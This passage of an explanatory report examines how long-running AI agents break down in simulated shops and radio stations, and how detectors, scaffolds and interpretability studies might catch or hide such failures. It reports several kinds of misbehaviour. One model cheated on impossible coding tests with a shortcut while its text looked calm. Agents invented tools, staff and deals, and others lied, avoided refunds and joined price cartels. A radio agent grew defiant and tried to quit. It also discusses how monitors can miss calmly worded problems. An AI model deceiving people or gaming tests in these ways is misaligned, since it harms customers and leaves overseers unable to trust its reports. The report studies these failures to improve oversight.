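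Two members of the research team checked 200 excerpts from the runs, at first without knowing where Sentry had intervened. Their consensus matched Sentry's decision on whether to intervene in 86.0% of the excerpts, and matched the recovery judgment in 81.8% of the 99 cases where that applied. Sentry had intervened in more than half of the excerpts, whereas a long-running agent may work normally for days.

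When breakdowns are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber the breakdowns it catches. Suppose 10 of 1,000 excerpts contain a breakdown, and a detector correctly classifies 86% of the excerpts with a breakdown and 86% of those without. It catches about nine breakdowns and raises about 139 false alarms. A builder using this detector should start with an intervention that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as having the agent compare its inventory with its orders. The scaffold could reserve restarts for alarms that persist.

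### Reading the logs

In August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines and more than 500 customers. Its staff could still read nearly every customer conversation, but not all the agents' reasoning and tool calls, so they had models read those too. One group of models read short stretches of messages as they came in and reported obvious problems. The stretches overlapped so that related messages were less likely to be separated. These models often couldn't tell whether an agent's claim was true because they had so little context.

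Andon Labs therefore also had a reasoning model occasionally review much longer stretches of the logs. This can reveal problems that develop slowly, but only after they have happened. Each agent also received a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions, and the reviewers could read these reflections too.

The report doesn't give the number of problems each kind of review found or missed. Backlund admitted to Latent Space in 2026 that the company probably misses some things, so its published incidents are a minimum, and agents that broke down quietly may be underrepresented among them.

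Requiring human approval for purchases and emails can prevent harm even if nobody notices the breakdown. A customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget asked one agent for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing them, but a reviewer stopped the email. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person still had to approve it. But rejecting an action doesn't repair the agent, which may keep proposing similar ones.

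### Tone and identity

An agent can become grandiose or forget what it is while its tool calls still look normal. Andon Labs found that exaggerated language seemed to build up over time, and in extreme cases created such a sense of urgency that agents stopped using their tools efficiently. If the language usually changes first, a tone detector could give an early warning.

The simplest detector would count capitals, emojis and words such as "apocalypse" in the agent's messages and compare the counts with those from its first week of work. The agent that wrote about a nuclear payment apocalypse would have stood out at once. Grouping messages by content, as Andon Labs did when it found the religious and existential group, could also pick up words nobody had thought to list. But Andon Labs grouped the messages afterwards, and Petersson doesn't say how accurate the labels were.

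A tone detector would miss an agent that makes things up in a calm tone. One agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts and, when questioned, gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. A program could have checked that name against the agent's real tools. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team, which checking a staff list would have revealed.

The same method could catch a change of identity. The scaffold would keep a short record stating that the agent is software, has no body and works for a particular shop. A model would pick out what the agent says about itself, and a program or a second model would compare those statements with the record. Claudius's promise to deliver orders in a blue blazer would fail this check because it implies that the agent has a body.

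Few of these signals have been compared with human judgment:

| Signal | What it could catch | Comparison with human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call entropy | Sudden variety in tool use | None reported |
| Identical tool calls | Exact loops | None reported |
| Sentry's detector | Stalled work, invented facts, drift from the objective | Agreed on 86.0% of 200 excerpts |
| Capitals, emojis and unusual words | Grandiose or despairing tone | None reported |
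| Claims checked against a fixed record | Invented tools, colleagues or identity | None reported |
| The Salesforce team's echoing judge | Loss of an assigned role | Agreed on 91.1% of 150 conversations |

The evidence for detecting a change of role is strongest for the echoing judge, but it read short conversations after they had ended. Sentry's audit doesn't give separate results for drift from the objective, and Sentry has no category for tone or identity. Andon Labs' logs would be a good test for both. People could mark where an agent's tone or identity changed. A detector's developers could then run it on the same logs from the beginning and count how many changes it caught, how early it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised.

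## Whether breakdowns become rarer or only less visible

Suppose a tone detector raises ten alarms about a shop agent in March. The builder then tells the agent to write calmly, and in April the detector raises one. The agent may have become steadier, or it may still be breaking down in language that the detector doesn't recognise.

### A test for the difference

A scaffold reduces breakdowns if they happen less often and do less damage with the same model and workload. For example, a simulated shop might run for 100 weeks without a manager agent and have ten breakdowns that cost $2,000 in total. If the same shop with a manager has five breakdowns that cost $800, the manager has reduced them. If it still has ten but they cost only $800, the manager has contained the damage without making breakdowns rarer.

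A scaffold hides breakdowns if the damage shifts to something nobody measures, if the tendency returns when the builder removes a prompt, or if internal signs of trouble persist while the agent's text looks calm. Complete records would reveal damage that has shifted, and a builder can check whether the tendency returns by removing the prompt from a test copy of the agent for a week. Checking for internal signs is harder because it requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading text and writing a reply. Companies that rent a model from its developer usually can't see its activations.

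The test also needs many runs. If one run in ten breaks down and a scaffold halves that rate, a builder needs about 435 runs with the scaffold and 435 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five runs without a breakdown are compatible with a true breakdown rate of up to 45%.

### The designs against the test

Adding the manager agent, Cash, to Anthropic's shop may have only shifted some of the losses from discounts to refunds and store credits, which rose as discounts fell. Anthropic gives no dollar total for everything the shop gave away, and a comparison of shops with and without Cash would need one. The comparison should also count the all-night conversations between Claudius and Cash, a kind of breakdown that wasn't possible before Cash arrived because Claudius had no colleague to talk to.

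More aggressive prompting eventually ended those conversations, but Anthropic does not report removing the prompt to see whether they came back. A prompt that works only while it is in place is still useful but fragile, because summaries often omit instructions about how to work and builders rewrite their prompts when they change models.

A turn limit contains the damage by ending the conversation, but it doesn't change the agents. It need not hide breakdowns if the scaffold records how often conversations reach the limit. A message format that makes an agent state its role may do more, since echoing was much less common with it. But the researchers tested the format on fewer models and looked for echoing only in completed conversations. A better comparison would use the same models with and without the format, include failed conversations, and hide the role field from whoever judges them.

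The evidence on evaluator agents concerns software faults. Nobody seems to have run the same model for weeks with and without an evaluator and then searched both logs for breakdowns. Studies of memory have a similar gap.

The procurement experiment on checklists comes closer to meeting the test because it kept the model and the projects the same. The agent made fewer mistakes when it was given an instruction about the current step. Adding a program that refused forbidden actions improved results further, mostly by containing mistakes the agent still made. An agent that keeps trying to order the same certificate still tends to make that mistake, and a count of refused attempts would show this. The experiment would have to run much longer to provide evidence about breakdowns.

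Restarts seem to have contained Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early. They probably did not change the tendency itself, since Anthropic dropped them when it moved to Opus 4.5, which mostly no longer wrapped up early. Running Sonnet 4.5 on the same long jobs with and without restarts, and publishing how often it wrapped up early, would show how much they helped. A restart also clears the text in which staff might have noticed a problem, unless the scaffold keeps the old log.

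Detectors have the best paired test. Sentry's developers copied failing agents and gave guidance to one copy in each pair, and more of the guided copies recovered. This shows that guidance ends failures sooner, but not whether it makes them rarer, because every pair started from an agent that was already failing. Following both copies for several hundred more steps would show whether the guided agents failed less often afterwards.

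### Did better models do the work?

These missing comparisons would matter less if newer models had stopped breaking down. The best evidence that they have stopped comes from Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to the benchmark that produced the FBI run. Backlund says current models last its full simulated year. He told Latent Space that the scaffold is deliberately minimal, with the same loop and clearly described tools for every model and few extras such as additional agents. Andon Labs wants to measure the models without favoring one that happens to suit the scaffold.

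Models that can finish the year in such a plain scaffold evidently don't need managers or detectors to do it. But Andon Labs changed the scaffold as well as the models. The first version dropped old messages as new ones arrived. The second uses the discount for text already processed. The agent would lose that discount if the start of its history kept changing, so the new scaffold probably handles old messages differently. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in it would show how much of the improvement came from the model, but Backlund doesn't mention such a run. Epoch AI notes that each model's score averages five runs, which is too few to measure a low breakdown rate for any one model.

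Lasting the year is also a lenient standard, since an agent that pays its fees and does little else may meet it. A coherent agent can also do other kinds of harm. The podcast's notes describe Claude lying, avoiding refunds and taking part in price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete. These aren't breakdowns, but a builder who only checks whether the agent is still trading would miss them.

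Recent models do not always last the year in other simulated shops either. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran an online retail business for five simulated years, one year at a time, with persistent memory and 18 tools. Four went bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two runs, as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled. A bankruptcy that early could result from ordinary overspending by an otherwise coherent agent. The highest earner, GPT-5.6 Sol, multiplied its starting money about 14 times but ranked 16th of 18 on avoiding fraud, so high earnings can hide a serious weakness.

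### Eight models in two scaffolds

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. Its agents ran an online store for 365 simulated days, choosing from 98,843 real products. They started with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and could list up to 50 products at once. Orders tied up cash immediately, while refunds and bad reviews arrived later. Every 12 hours the agent got a chance to act, called a decision window.

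Each of eight models ran the store three times in each of two scaffolds. ReAct was a minimal loop with the store's 26 tools. Hermes added planning, lasting memory, code execution and a way to save reusable skills. Both summarised long histories. The averages below give each model equal weight and follow from the study's published results. The last column is for three people with no experience of running an online store:

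| Average per run | ReAct | Hermes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final net assets (thousand yuan) | 23.2 | 35.6 | 217.6 |
| Orders | 1,252 | 2,144 | 9,442 |
| Fines per order (yuan) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Windows with any action, in the least active 30 days | 43% | 39% | 100% |

Net assets were 53.3% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and fines rose only in proportion to orders, so the losses did not shift into fines. The size of the gain is uncertain because almost 40% of it came from one model, Qwen3.7-Max, whose three runs with Hermes varied enormously. Without that model, the gain is about 36%. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between these two scaffolds, since the best model in ReAct earned about six times as much as the worst.

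Agents were no more persistent with Hermes, the richer scaffold. In their least active 30 days, five models acted in a larger share of windows with Hermes and three in a smaller share. Inactivity isn't always a breakdown, because a well-stocked store may need little attention. GPT-5.6 Sol earned more with Hermes even though its share fell from 99% to 66%. But a simple program that checked the store every day and filled empty slots from the market report earned more than six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold.

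Some cases with Hermes look like breakdowns. On day 104, one agent running on Kimi K2.6 concluded that its store could not recover, although it still had workable options. It then took no action in the store in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. Another, on Claude Opus 4.8, came to believe that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Its store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, although each product in the simulation had its own demand. A third agent, on Qwen3.7-Max, misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty slots. It corrected the mistake only after that day had passed.

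The Kimi agent's conclusion resembles the one that started the FBI run, but it led to inactivity instead of angry emails. A detector that looks for capital letters or repeated tool calls would have missed all three cases. The agent that removed its products had persistent memory, and Shi and colleagues use its notes to show how a local error can become a lasting policy. Counting such cases across all 24 runs in each scaffold would nearly provide the comparison that the shop experiments lack.

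### Four radio stations

Andon Labs also let models run radio stations, and some broke down publicly. It described the project in May 2026 in *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened*. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each got the same starting prompt, $20 and full control of the music, schedule and finances. They also had to find sponsors.

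The Claude station, then running on Haiku 4.5, became fixated on a news story about a fatal political incident and spent the rest of its money on protest songs. Andon Labs thinks the story was probably arbitrary, and that different news would have set off the same behaviour. The agent later took an interest in strikes, questioned its working conditions and tried to quit. On 4 March, it broadcast that the system was "designed to keep me performing". Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement, but the agent treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant. The automatic reminder in Vending-Bench had also failed to end a refusal.

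Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best presenter. After 96 hours, it was pairing historical disasters with ironic songs, and it later lapsed into corporate jargon. "Stay in the manifest" appeared in 99% of its broadcasts for 84 days, up to 229 times a day. Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, roughly 40,000 times in all. The GPT station stayed calm and competent throughout.

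The stations shared a starting prompt and a simple scaffold, so the model probably explains much of the difference between them. With only one station per model, chance could also explain some of it. A radio station may be a harder test of coherence than a vending machine, because the agent has no stock or orders to check its output against and mostly produces more of its own words. This is a guess, but it fits how Cash and Claudius drifted at night.

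In April, Andon Labs moved the Claude station to Opus 4.7, and The Decoder describes the station as "apparently more stable" since then. It is unclear whether the new model was given the old station's history, and a few weeks is a short test compared with the months before. Andon Labs has since moved the stations to the scaffold it uses for its store and café, partly because it blames the earlier, simple scaffold for the stations' poor business results. Any further improvement could therefore come from the new model or the new scaffold, as was the case in the shop.

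Grok's station shows that counting one symptom can mislead. After a switch to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained any speech. When it did speak, it sounded more human but also invented sponsorship deals. A detector that counted repeated broadcasts would have recorded a large improvement even though the station had almost stopped speaking.

### Calm text and internal states

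To find out whether calm text can conceal a problem, researchers have to look inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its activations as it read them back. For each emotion e, they computed a pattern:

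v(e) = average activation for stories about e − average activation across all emotions

They then removed parts of the pattern that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The pattern for "afraid" responds to more than emotional words, since it grew stronger as a user reported taking a larger and more dangerous dose of a painkiller in an otherwise identical message.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same study, describes experiments with programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to sum a list of numbers faster than was possible, but it could pass the tests with a shortcut that would fail on other lists. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed.

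To check whether the pattern influenced the cheating, the researchers added it to the model's activations while it worked, a technique called steering. Adding "calm" reduced cheating, while reducing "calm" made the model cheat more and fill its text with outbursts in capitals. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text read as methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

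This is good evidence that calm text can accompany a harmful internal state, because the researchers created that state. It doesn't show how often such a state arises without steering. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything, and the evidence doesn't depend on whether it does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a reply to the study, finds only partial support for calling these states emotions. It argues that they influence the model's output without the wider changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. A builder can use the pattern as a warning sign whether or not it is called an emotion.

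The "desperate" pattern also became active deep in a coding session, when the model noticed that it was using up its tokens. The same model tended to finish early near what it took to be the end of its context window, though one example can't show that the pattern caused this. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting activity that stores the assistant's emotional state. The model can instead recover such a state by looking back at earlier text. If so, clearing the context window might remove much of the problem unless the handoff file brings it back, but the study didn't test this.

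In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested whether training a model to sound calmer also makes it calmer internally. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer, for up to eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached a score of 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. When GPT-5 mini rescored 260 replies, 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

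The researchers first tried reassurance, telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would also count as success. In three-turn conversations, this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They then trained the model to favour calm replies over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of replies to the same puzzles. Across all the tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics or reasoning.

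Some of the calm examples still seemed distressed, including one with a score of 0 that contained the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The scoring may therefore miss mild distress, but this would hardly explain such a large drop in severe cases.

To look for emotion inside the model, Soligo and colleagues measured how strongly its middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words. They ran the original and retrained models on the same frustrated conversations, so calmer text could not explain lower scores. Scores for negative emotion peaked at 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and 0.5 in the retrained one. Training only the later layers, which are closer to the final choice of words, barely reduced the distress, while training layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. In Gemma, then, calmer text came with lower internal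 scores for negative emotion. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden emotion is hard to detect reliably when there is little besides the text to check the measure against.

One of these studies altered the model's activations and the other altered its training. Neither tested a scaffold, such as a manager agent or a turn limit, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The reassuring words in the Gemma study come closest to a scaffold change, but that study compared the model's internals only for the training. Researchers could fill this gap by running two agents on an open model in a private channel, with and without a prompt that forbids rambling, and measuring both the text and the activations.

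### Containing the damage or keeping the warning

Containing the damage may be enough for a company that runs a shop. If a spending limit stops a bad purchase and the email tool rejects the FBI's address, the business is safe whatever is happening inside the model. The company can install such limits today but probably can't read the model's activations.

Calmer messages may remove part of a spiral's cause as well as hide its symptoms, because the agent's own messages help sustain the spiral. The Gemma study offers some support for this. The retrained model rarely became distressed by itself, but when the researchers started it partway through a very distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more. A model that almost never enters a spiral may therefore still be unable to leave one that is already in its context.

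An email that the scaffold blocks does no harm, but it shows someone monitoring the agent for safety what the agent might do with broader permissions. Andon Labs' staff noticed the all-night conversations partly because they were full of capital letters and emojis. Two agents that encouraged each other just as foolishly in plain business language might have gone unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to hide what is going on inside, and Soligo and colleagues warn that suppressing emotion in a model's reasoning could remove a useful signal. The Gemma results suggest that such masking is not inevitable, but the researchers expect it to become a greater concern with more capable models.

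These two aims conflict only when a fix changes what the agent writes. Spending limits and human approval don't change its text, and a scaffold can log every refusal. But a prompt that bans capitals also removes a cue that reviewers could use to notice a breakdown. If dramatic text is making a breakdown worse, a scaffold could save the original message where reviewers can read it and put a plain version in the agent's context, so that the agent has less drama to copy.
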